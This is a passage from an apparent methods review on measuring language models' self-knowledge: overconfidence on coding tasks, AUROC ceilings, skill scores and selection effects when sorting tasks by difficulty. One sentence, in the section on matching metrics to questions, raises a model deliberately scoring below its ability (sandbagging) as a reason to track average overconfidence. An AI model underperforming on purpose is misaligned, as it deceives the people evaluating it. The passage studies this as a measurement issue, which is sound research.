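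The second experiment tested whether models would learn from failure. Each model received nine coding contracts in a row, with its earlier decisions, solutions and results still in view. Each contract came from one of two pools, tasks that every model had solved or tasks that every model had failed, and the 512 sequences covered every possible order of the two. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did learn, in a sense. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the right number, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 stayed about as overconfident as before and kept earning roughly nothing.

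Sonnet earned more because it accepted fewer contracts, but its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, however well it ranks them. If the same model accepts only the half it rates highest, and 70% of those succeed, it earns 0.20 dollars per contract offered. Barkan and colleagues report the same pattern for the other models whose profits rose most. Every model's average prediction stayed above 0.5, even though half the contracts came from the failed pool.

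Randomness is a less plausible explanation for a low AUROC here than in the first experiment, because the two pools leave out most tasks with variable results. If the success rates in the two pools were 0.95 and 0.05, the AUROC ceiling would be 0.95. Picking tasks this way tests whether a model can separate what it can do from what it can't, but provides little evidence about tasks in between.

The third experiment tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on long tasks, using 499 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. A model could take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. This time, four of the models could reason before answering.

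All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected predictions to improve. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked the tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after the first action. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they went on to fail slowly caught up. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

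The outcomes are the same at every step, so their randomness cannot explain why the average prediction rose. It is also a poor explanation for the falling AUROC. As an attempt proceeds, the model can see the results of more of its random choices, so a forecaster who used all the available information should rank the tasks increasingly well. The Sonnet models instead ranked them worse late in the task. This is the clearest sign of poor self-assessment in the three experiments, although judging work in progress may be a different skill from predicting success in advance.

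The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the amount of overconfidence may well have changed.

### Ratings of effort, ability and confidence

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven aspects of their work from 1 to 10, including confidence, effort, ability and how pleasant the task was. They reversed the effort ratings, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success, and scored every rating with AUROC and the Murphy decomposition.

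Effort generally did best, particularly on hard tasks. These are some of the results on hard tasks:

| Model | Rating | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | Confidence | 0.150 | 0.043 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | Effort | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Confidence | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Effort | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Confidence | 0.248 | 0.011 |
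| Llama 3.3 70B | Effort | 0.013 | 0.050 |

Llama 3.3 70B's confidence ratings were far too high and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A single Brier score would have combined these two separate faults. One exception to the average result is that, on the easier tasks, Claude's confidence had a lower calibration error (0.007) than its effort rating (0.041).

The low calibration error of effort deserves some caution because a rating from 1 to 10 is not a probability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. If a model's lowest confidence rating is 7, that 7 counts as a prediction of certain failure. The calibration error depends heavily on this rescaling. Gemini 3.0 Flash's self-esteem ratings had a calibration error of 0.709 on the easier tasks, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.84 between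 the rescaled rating and the success rate. The gap is probably due more to the rescaling than to the model.

Resolution is safer because it depends on which answers share a bin, and stretching the scale doesn't change the bins. Effort's advantage in resolution is therefore the more convincing result. Stretching the scale doesn't change the AUROC either. On hard tasks, the best of the seven ratings beat confidence by an average of 6.7 percentage points for the proprietary models and 8.9 for the open ones. Some of this gain is guaranteed, because confidence is one of the seven and the best can't score below it.

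The pleasantness ratings are a real example of the constant forecaster. For Phi-4 14B, a small open model, their calibration error on the easier tasks was 0.020, compared with 0.127 for confidence, but their resolution was 0.000. Bhattacharyya and colleagues examined the low ECE of some of these emotional ratings and found that the models mostly gave numbers near the middle of the scale, whether their answers were right or wrong.

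The models gave these ratings after answering, so a good rating may reflect signs that a particular answer had gone well. To test advance predictions, Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran another experiment where models rated themselves first and could then decline to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, 35.2% of the answers it gave were correct if it first considered its confidence, and 39.4% if it first considered effort. Gemini's ratings ranked the questions fairly well, but it almost never declined one. GPT-4.1 similarly made little use of information about its chances in the contract experiment.

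The same study found that failures were easier to predict on tasks that required recalling facts than on tasks that required reasoning. Tao and colleagues found the opposite, with better uncertainty estimates in subjects like mathematics than in subjects like law. The studies used different questions, models and measures, any of which could explain the conflict. The spread of success rates may also have differed. If a model succeeds only some of the time on most of the reasoning tasks in one set, the AUROC ceiling for that set is low, and its failures will look unpredictable however well the model estimates its chances of success. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that real uncertainty in the chain of reasoning may limit how well models can assess themselves. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would show how much of the difference between the studies is due to the spread of success rates.

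### Matching the metric to the question

Predictions used to decide whether to attempt a task need to fall on the right side of the threshold that the stakes set. The most direct measure is the average profit or loss from acting on them. If the stakes vary or are unknown, the excess loss is a good substitute, because it penalises wrong probabilities at every level.

If the aim is to choose which tasks to hand over first, only their order matters. AUROC is then the natural measure, but a researcher should report its ceiling too.

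Forecasting the total number of successes is the least demanding use of a model's predictions. The informed and constant forecasters both predict 50 successes on the 100 tasks, and the overclaiming forecaster predicts 59. Knowing which tasks will succeed doesn't help here, so measuring average overconfidence is enough. This measure would matter if a model were deliberately trying to score below its ability because, as Barkan and colleagues point out, an overconfident model would tend to undershoot its target score.

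Comparing self-knowledge across models is the hardest case because, even on the same tasks, models have different success rates, and so different irreducible losses and AUROC ceilings. Only the excess loss removes this difference directly, and measuring it requires repeated attempts at each task.

| Question | Metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model attempt or decline this task? | Average profit at the actual stakes, or excess loss if the stakes vary | The threshold, and the profit from attempting everything and from declining everything |
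| Which tasks is the model most likely to solve? | AUROC | The highest AUROC the spread of success rates allows |
| How many tasks will the model solve in total? | Average overconfidence | Its standard error |
| Which model knows its own success rates better? | Excess loss, from at least two attempts per task | Each model's calibration error and grouping loss |

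## Whether the outcome of a single attempt can be foreseen

Before an attempt, the best available prediction is the success rate. Once the attempt is under way, the steps taken so far may help predict how it will end. Suppose a coding agent has a success rate of 0.5 on a task. It edits the right file first in half of its attempts, and 80% of those succeed. When it edits the wrong file first, only 20% succeed. Before the attempt, a forecaster can do no better than predict 0.5, which gives an irreducible Brier loss of 0.25. After seeing which file the agent edits first, the forecaster can predict 0.8 or 0.2, which lowers the irreducible loss to 0.16.

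More generally, let p_t be the probability of success given everything that has happened up to step t. Then

p(1 − p) = average of p_t(1 − p_t) + variance of p_t.

The left side is the irreducible loss before the attempt. The first term on the right is the irreducible loss at step t, and the variance (0.09 in the example) is the part that the steps so far have resolved. How much of the loss is irreducible therefore depends on when the prediction is made.

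In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) treat p_t as the correct target for an agent that states its chance of success at every step. A researcher could estimate p_t by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting the successes. p_t can rise or fall during an attempt, but its average over many attempts stays at the success rate. For example, if the success rate is 0.5, p_t might rise to 0.8 in half the attempts and fall to 0.2 in the other half. The average of well-calibrated predictions therefore can't drift during the attempts, so the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues found on long coding tasks is enough to show a calibration error.

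### Comparing tasks and comparing attempts

A prediction made during a successful attempt can be higher than one made during a failed attempt for reasons unrelated to how either attempt is going. The successful attempt may have been at an easier task, or the two predictions may come from different points in the work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these reasons with four versions of the AUROC, which differ only in what they compare:

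| Version | What it compares | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, position in the attempt, foresight about the attempt |
| Between tasks | The same steps, with each prediction replaced by the average for its task | Mainly task difficulty |
| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Position in the attempt, foresight about the attempt |
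| Within a task, same step | As above, but only steps with the same number | Foresight about the attempt |

Pooled AUROC can be high when within-task AUROC is at chance. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two real software tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a forecaster states 0.9 for every attempt at the first task and 0.1 for every attempt at the second. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 success-failure pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the forecaster ranks the pair correctly. It ranks one pair incorrectly and ties the other 18, in which both attempts are at the same task. The pooled AUROC is 0.90 and the within-task AUROC is 0.5.

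The informed forecaster from the invented example would also have a within-task AUROC of 0.5, because it gives one number per task before any attempt begins. Perfect self-knowledge is expected to produce this result when predictions are made in advance.

Pairs from the same task have little influence on the pooled figure. If w is their share of all pairs, then

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC on same-task pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on pairs from different tasks).

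The share w is 18% with two tasks, but it was only 0.07% in the 5,000 attempts at 500 tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. With one attempt per task it is zero, and Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC from such a study, however high, cannot by itself show that a predictor detects anything about the attempt.

The step at which confidence is measured matters because successful attempts often end early, while failed ones run until they hit a limit. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds after 5 steps and another fails after 30, and the agent's confidence falls by one point per step in both. Comparing every step of the first with every step of the second gives a within-task AUROC of 0.92, although the agent stated the same confidence in both attempts at every step they shared. Comparing only steps with the same number gives 0.5. It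 is reasonable for confidence to fall, since an attempt that has already lasted 20 steps is less likely to succeed, but a step counter would provide the same information.

The within-task versions can use only tasks with at least one success and one failure. In the invented example, ten attempts per task would produce an average of 22.5 success-failure pairs on each boundary task and 4.3 on each easy or hard one. The boundary tasks are a fifth of the tasks but supply 57% of the pairs. Within-task results therefore depend heavily on boundary tasks, and a benchmark with few of them gives imprecise results.

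### Training an agent to predict its outcome

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to state after each action the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The training reward included a Brier score comparing these probabilities with the eventual outcome. The tests used three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated shopping).

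In one set of experiments, the model learned from recorded attempts, one per task. These were the pooled AUROCs on held-out recordings:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with step number and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

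A simple formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output beat the trained model in two of the three environments, despite the trained model's seemingly large gains. When Hathidara removed what this formula could explain, the trained model's predictions kept some of their signal, while the untrained model's fell to about chance. The remaining signal could still reflect only task difficulty, because Hathidara had one recording per task and so couldn't compare attempts at the same task. The WebShop result also rests on about 20 successful steps.

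Training the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld made the other comparisons possible. The test set had 128 tasks, but only 15 to 20 of them, depending on the agent, produced both successes and failures. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. These are the results for the first three steps, where the step number alone gives an AUROC of 0.50:

| Version of the AUROC | Untrained | Trained, range over four rewards |
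|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within a task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

The pooled and between-task scores rose under all four rewards, although only one of the between-task increases was statistically significant. On tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training, the within-task score fell slightly under all four. Each of these changes was calculated from between 7 and 13 tasks, and the 95% intervals are wide. The largest fall was 0.092, with an interval from a fall of 0.262 to a rise of 0.062. When only equal step numbers were compared, over whole attempts, the untrained agent scored 0.633, with an interval from 0.565 to 0.715. The agent could therefore already predict the outcomes of individual attempts to some extent, and training did not detectably change this ability.

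In one comparison, however, the agent with the best pooled score did better within tasks than an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format. The difference was 0.127, with an interval from 0.062 to 0.189, but the comparison used only five tasks.

The clearest change came at the first step, when the agent has chosen an action but not yet seen its effect. The pooled AUROC there rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while the within-task score stayed at chance. The trained agent had mostly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, and there is much less evidence that it learned to recognise which attempts would fail. Recognising such tasks is still self-knowledge in the sense used so far, since it means knowing how success rates differ between tasks. The agent's calibration also improved sharply, but much of that came from learning how rarely it succeeds.

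Hathidara reports a more hopeful result on TextWorld, where training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three, with both intervals above zero. But over the first three steps, the untrained agent, the trained agent and the format-only agent all scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so training seems to have brought the agent only up to chance level. Hathidara also could not separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of learning the format.

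### How early an attempt shows its outcome

In much larger collections of attempts, the early turns also give little indication of how each attempt will end. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained separate programs to predict failure from an agent's actions and messages. On about 80,000 coding attempts by three Llama 3 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,000 attempts by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. These programs observe the agents from outside, so the results don't measure how well the agents could have predicted their own failures.

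Across 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models. It was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The benchmark had only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model, so each model's figure is very rough.

A low score early in an attempt doesn't always mean that the monitor is poor. The formula for the highest possible AUROC also applies within a task, with p_t in place of the success rates. In the two-file example, it gives a maximum of 0.5 before the agent chooses a file and 0.80 afterwards. If the early steps of real attempts rarely change the chance of success, no monitor can score well on them.

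Studies of models answering questions show a similar pattern. Bulut rebuilt a published method that reads a model's internal activity after the first four tokens of its answer and predicts whether the answer will be right. On 128 mathematics problems, the pooled AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it was 0.496, about chance, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. A probe built to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, a small signal that was strongest in three problems where failures were rare. In two of these, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the correct ones, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning, which is plausibly a fault in a single attempt that can be detected from the start.

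*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested a different signal, how concentrated a model's token probabilities are on a few candidates. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that this signal carried information about the question's difficulty early in an answer. It also carried weaker information about whether that particular answer was right, mostly near the end. They used the early signal to decide how many answers to sample and the late one to weight the answers in a vote. This cut generated tokens by 82% compared with always sampling 256 answers, with slightly higher accuracy (79.5% against 78.7%).

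Only within-task discrimination helps in choosing among several answers to one question, because a signal that merely marks some questions as easier gives every answer to a given question the same weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defined a measure of within-task discrimination for this purpose.

Some evidence suggests that the outcome can be predicted earlier. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe of a model's internal activity over the prompt and the first 48 tokens predicted whether an answer would be correct before it was stated, with an AUROC of 0.758. A baseline with information about the question did about as well across questions, but the probe kept some signal when comparing two answers to the same question.

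### Predictions before, during and after coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared predictions made before, during and after attempts at 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task once, and a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The copy could read the project's files but not run the code. Before the attempt it was given only the task and the files, during the attempt it was also given the work so far, and afterwards it was given the finished change. In another version of the last stage, the researchers asked the copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

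| Model | Base rate | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Overconfidence after bug search | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | 26 points | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | 20 points | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

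Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but it estimated its chance of success at 99% on average before the attempt and 77% when reviewing the finished work. Bad luck cannot explain these gaps, because the standard error of a 22% success rate over 100 tasks is only about 4 percentage points.

The ranking results are much less certain. Every model ranked the tasks better before the attempt than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals overlap heavily. For Claude, the interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The three models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments.

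With only one attempt per task, we don't know the highest AUROC that predictions made in advance could reach. Once the code change exists, the ceiling should be close to 1, because whether the change passes the tests is already determined. Randomness during the attempt therefore can't explain the low scores of 0.51 to 0.58 in the ordinary reviews. The reviewers weren't allowed to run code, which may partly explain these scores. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassured the reviewers and drew their attention away from the difficulty of the task. Because the reviews covered different tasks, a reviewer could have scored above chance just by recognising the hard ones. Having reviewers assess several finished changes for each task would show whether they can tell good work from bad.

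Searching for bugs reduced every model's overconfidence, but it lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12). This brought GPT's average estimate closer to the base rate without helping to distinguish successes from failures. Gemini's estimates fell by 0.05 on successes and 0.18 on failures, and Claude's by 0.08 and 0.16. The larger drop on failures would be an improvement in judgement if it held up on more tasks, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

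The average predictions of success fell during the attempts. Claude's fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, whereas well-calibrated predictions would have averaged 27%, its base rate, at both points. Claude's confidence also fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed than on those that failed, so the drop did not help identify which attempts would fail.

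### What to score each prediction against

Predictions made before an attempt should be scored against the success rate, and predictions made during or after it against the outcome of that attempt. Scoring both against the success rate would penalise a good monitor. In the example of the two files, one monitor might predict 0.8 after the right choice and 0.2 after the wrong one, while another predicts 0.5 regardless of the choice. Against the success rate of 0.5, the first has an average squared error of 0.09 and the second has an error of zero. Against the outcomes, the first has the lower error, at 0.16 compared with 0.25.

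Brier scores may improve late in an attempt only because less of the outcome is left to chance. To remove this effect, a researcher can save the state of the work, continue from it in two separate runs, and multiply the two prediction errors, as in the two-attempt estimate of excess loss. For a coding agent, this requires restoring the files and the conversation exactly. Once the work is finished, there is nothing left to rerun, and chance remains only in the grading.

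The prediction should also be made at a point that a user could identify during the attempt. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of each attempt, which requires knowing how long the attempt will last. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that this can leak information about the outcome. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had access to about as much of the work, and the attempt's final length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.61. Asking for the estimate after a fixed number of steps avoids this leak.

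## Base rates and selection effects that distort comparisons across difficulty

To find out whether self-knowledge is worse near the boundary, a researcher has to compare boundary tasks with easier and harder ones. Besides chance in the outcomes, this comparison can mislead because success rates differ between groups of tasks, a cautious model's predictions happen to fit some tasks better than others, and the researcher may have put tasks in the wrong group. Some of these problems exaggerate a decline in self-knowledge near the boundary, and others hide one.

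### Scores that need no knowledge of the tasks

A forecaster that always answers "yes" needs no knowledge of any particular task, yet in the invented example its accuracy falls from 95% on easy tasks to 50% on boundary tasks, just as the informed forecaster's does. Raw accuracy therefore overstates any decline in self-knowledge near the boundary.

A skill score corrects for this by subtracting what a simple rule would have scored. For yes-or-no predictions, the rule always gives the more common outcome. For stated probabilities, it always states the base rate m, which earns a Brier score of m(1 − m). That score is the sum of V, the variance of the success rates in the group, and W, the average of p(1 − p). A forecaster's own Brier score is W plus its average excess loss, so the difference is

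skill = V − average excess loss.

The irreducible loss W has cancelled, which is what a comparison across difficulty needs. (Weather forecasters usually divide this difference by the rule's score, which puts W back into the result.)

The correction works only if the rule knows the base rate of the group in question. Suppose the researcher instead uses the base rate of all 100 tasks, 0.5, as the rule for every group. These are the Brier skill scores under both choices:

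| Forecaster | Easy, overall rule | Boundary, overall rule | Easy, group's own rule | Boundary, group's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | −0.2025 | 0 |
| Overclaiming | 0.2025 | −0.2025 | 0 | −0.2025 |

The informed forecaster's knowledge is perfect everywhere, but its skill still falls near the boundary under the overall rule. If we use each group's own rule instead, only the overclaiming forecaster's skill falls there.

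A skill of zero does not show that a model lacks self-knowledge. Even the informed forecaster scores zero within each group, because all the tasks in a group have the same success rate and there is nothing more to know. The highest possible skill is V, so a narrow range of success rates limits skill too. If the boundary tasks had rates spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, the maximum would be 0.021. For easy tasks spread evenly from 0.9 to 1, it would be 0.0008. Skill is therefore useful for discounting scores that anyone could reach, but excess loss is better for comparing groups when there are repeated attempts.

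A researcher can check for a base-rate effect by computing the rule's score in every group and reporting it beside the model's. If the two scores rise and fall together, the pattern comes mostly from the tasks.

### A benchmark scored on skill

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026) scored 18 models this way. It asked nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, how often its code would contain a loop, or how likely it was to be correct. Each model had five runs of 100 examples each, drawn equally from sets of mathematics, programming, safety and social bias questions.

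Raw scores run from 0 to 1, and for a stated probability the score is one minus the squared error. The researchers subtract the score of a "dummy predictor" that uses only the distribution of the model's behaviour. It predicts the most common answer for multiple-choice questions and the average value for numerical ones. In their example, a model's answers change after only 5% of edits, so the model would get a raw score of 0.95 by always predicting "no change".

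Raw scores are just as easy to misread on the self-accuracy task, in which the model sees the correct answer and predicts whether its own would match. On the social bias question described earlier, where all five sampled answers were wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 60% chance that it would be right. Its raw score of 0.64 looks respectable even though the prediction was bad, because always predicting 50% scores at least 0.75 on every question. Six frontier models averaged 0.789 on this task, and 0.759 when the researchers hid the correct answer. If those models succeeded on more than about 70% of the questions, always predicting their average success rate would have scored higher than 0.789.

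Three untrained open models had skill scores of −0.048 (Llama-3.1-8B), −0.028 (Qwen3-8B) and +0.012 (gpt-oss-20b) on this task. They did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a rule that ignored the question. The 0.789 average comes from a different set of six models, and the result for these three may not carry over to frontier models.

Formatting also affects these figures, because an answer that the scoring program can't read counts as the largest possible error. This lowers skill without any change in self-knowledge. After training on a mixture of the tasks, all three models had higher average skill. But better answers accounted for only 38% of gpt-oss-20b's improvement in raw score and 45% of Llama's, compared with 88% of Qwen's. The rest came from giving readable answers more often. On self-accuracy alone, Llama's skill rose to +0.026 and Qwen's to −0.003, while gpt-oss-20b's fell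 to −0.044.

A skill score also depends on the rule that sets its baseline. For two of the nine tasks, where the model writes free text, the dummy predictor scores zero by definition, so the whole raw score counts as skill. Those two tasks dominate the averages. Qwen3-8B's average skill before training was +0.108 over all nine tasks but −0.013 over the other seven. The corresponding figures are +0.080 and −0.027 for gpt-oss-20b, and −0.007 and −0.104 for Llama. The highest average on the leaderboard, +0.147 for DeepSeek-V3.1, is probably due in large part to the same two tasks.

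To limit costs, the leaderboard used one sampled answer per prompt, so the measured success rate on a self-accuracy question is always 0 or 1. This does not bias the skill score much, because the irreducible loss cancels. The dummy predictor has a slight advantage because its average comes from the same outcomes it predicts, but with 100 examples this advantage is at most 0.0025. Noise is a bigger problem. With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks in the invented example, the informed forecaster's skill of 0.162 has a standard error of about 0.018, and averaging five such runs reduces that error to 0.008. With errors this large, gpt-oss-20b's +0.012 could easily be luck.

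Using single samples distorts results more when the question is whether an edit changes the answer. If a model gives either of two answers equally often and the edit has no effect, one sample from each version of the prompt will still differ half the time, and those cases will be labeled "changed". The researchers set the temperature to 0, which should prevent most of this, but reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran at a temperature of 1. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, average skill stayed within its original 95% interval when the number of samples per prompt changed. But that interval extends about 0.034 either way, so the check could miss effects as large as most of the self-accuracy skills above.

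### How hedging hides a decline

A model that avoids extreme predictions will have low excess loss on boundary tasks, which it solves about half the time, whether or not it can identify them. In the extreme case, a model that always predicts 50% has zero excess loss only on these tasks, so a researcher comparing difficulty groups might conclude that its self-knowledge is best where success is least predictable.

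Milder hedging can erase a real decline. Suppose the overclaiming forecaster moves all its numbers halfway towards 0.5, so that it states 0.725 on easy and boundary tasks and 0.275 on hard ones.

| Forecaster | Excess loss, easy | Excess loss, boundary | Excess loss, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | 0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| Overclaiming, moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.0506 | 0.0506 | 0.0506 |
| Either one, after relabelling | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0 |

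The cautious version has the same excess loss at every level of difficulty, but it is no better at distinguishing boundary tasks from easy ones. Caution reduced its error on the boundary tasks and added errors elsewhere.

The last row shows that relabelling fixes the problem if the replacement values come from other tasks of the same kinds. Both 0.95 and 0.725 become 0.8, so the two forecasters become identical and the excess loss is again largest near the boundary. The researcher has to use one set of replacements for all levels of difficulty, because using a separate set for each group would give the forecaster information about which group each task belonged to.

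Relabelling can't help with the constant forecaster, whose only prediction is already correct on average, but the problem is visible in its predictions. If a model's average prediction barely changes between easy, boundary and hard tasks, its low excess loss on boundary tasks is no evidence that it recognises them. The researcher should therefore report discrimination over the whole range of difficulty alongside each group's excess loss.

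### How learning the base rate looks like self-knowledge

A model that has learned how often it succeeds can hedge by predicting roughly that rate for every task, rather than one half. This lowers its ECE without requiring any information about individual tasks.

Hathidara notes that much of the improvement in the trained household-task agent's calibration came from lowering its average confidence toward the success rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to attempts that eventually succeeded. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts are longer and contribute more steps. The untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, which is 0.418 above the step-level success rate, and this gap accounts for nearly all of its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.419. Training with each of four different rewards lowered average confidence to between 0.082 and 0.163 and ECE to between 0.053 and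 0.115.

A skill score measures improvement over a rule that always states the base rate. Stating 0.057 at every step gives a Brier score of 0.054. The untrained agent scored 0.250, far worse than the rule. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so they beat the rule by at most 0.010, and the intervals around their Brier scores were about 0.01 either way. Over the first three steps, the base rate was 0.201 and the rule would score 0.161, while the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157. They were somewhat better than the rule early on, but most of the large change in calibration required no ability to tell one task from another.

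Learning a low base rate can make a decline near the boundary look larger. In the invented example, the boundary and hard tasks alone have a base rate of 0.2. A forecaster who always states 0.2 has an excess loss of 0.0225 on the hard tasks and 0.09 on the boundary tasks. The forecaster has no information about either group, but 0.2 is closer to the hard tasks' success rate. Stating the base rate for every task can make forecasts at the boundary look better or worse, depending on how close the base rate is to one half, so a study should report the base rate along with the mix of tasks.

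### Sorting tasks by their own results

In the invented example, we know which tasks are boundary tasks. In practice, the researcher has to infer this from a limited number of attempts. A natural choice with four attempts per task is to call a task "boundary" if it has one, two or three successes, a measured rate between 25% and 75%. This is how the 100 tasks would be sorted on average:

| Successes out of 4 | Easy tasks | Boundary tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
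|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.6 | 1.25 | 0 | 33.8 |
| 1 to 3 | 7.4 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 32.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The model succeeds on all four attempts at most of the 40 easy tasks, but on about seven of them it fails at least once by chance. It also succeeds at least once by chance on about seven hard tasks. As a result, 46% of the tasks labelled "boundary" are really easy or hard.

If the researcher scores the predictions on the same four attempts used to sort the tasks, the sorting has already selected for bad luck among the easy tasks and good luck among the hard ones. The informed forecaster states 0.95 on the misfiled easy tasks, where the observed success rate is 0.73, and 0.05 on the misfiled hard tasks, where the observed rate is 0.27. This makes a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated, more so in the "boundary" group, where its ECE is 0.10, than among the tasks that succeeded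 every time, where it is 0.07. Both figures exclude the ECE's usual upward bias.

The correction for a limited number of attempts does not solve this problem because it assumes that the researcher has kept all the results, including the tasks on which all four attempts agreed. Sorting removes those tasks from the "boundary" group, so the correction subtracts too much there. The informed forecaster's corrected excess loss is −0.024 in that group, which makes the forecaster look better than perfect, against +0.012 among the tasks with four successes. Reusing the attempts can therefore distort the comparison in either direction, depending on the metric.

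Scoring on fresh attempts removes this bias, so the informed forecaster's excess loss is zero in every group. But the misfiled tasks are still in the "boundary" group, and they make a real decline there look about half as large as it is. The overclaiming forecaster's excess loss is 0.20 on true boundary tasks but averages only 0.11 across the group, because the forecaster is exactly right about the misfiled 46%.

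More attempts reduce the dilution, provided that the researcher keeps the band fixed. Some studies instead count any task with at least one success and one failure as intermediate. With four attempts the two definitions are the same, but they soon diverge:

| Attempts used for sorting | Misfiled, measured rate of 25% to 75% | Misfiled, any mixed result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 5% | 62% |
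| 20 | 1% | 72% |

With 20 attempts, an easy task has a 64% chance of at least one failure, so the "any mixed result" group gets steadily worse as the number of attempts grows. The fixed band improves because an easy task now needs at least five failures to enter it.

Real tasks are less neatly separated than these. Even with 20 attempts, a task with a true success rate of 0.8 has a 37% chance of an observed rate in the 25% to 75% band. Misclassifying this task matters less, because 0.8 is close to the border and a forecaster's knowledge is unlikely to change much between 0.75 and 0.8.

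Running the "boundary" tasks again can detect misfiling. Four fresh attempts at a task with a success rate of 0.5 all succeed or all fail only 12.5% of the time. In the group sorted on four attempts, this would happen on 44% of the tasks, so many of them are not near the boundary.

The basic remedy is to sort tasks on one set of attempts and score them on another, which removes the bias but not the dilution. With eight attempts per task, a researcher can sort on the first four and score on the last four, then swap the halves and average the two results so that every attempt is used for scoring.

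Tasks can also be sorted by a measure that doesn't depend on the model's own results, such as how long they take people or how often other models solve them. The tested model's luck can't affect such a measure, but the measure may misjudge how hard a task is for that model. If half of all other models solve a task, each of them may either always solve it or always fail it, and the tested model may do the same. Researchers should use fresh attempts to check that the tested model has intermediate success rates on the tasks in the middle group.

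### The hard-easy effect

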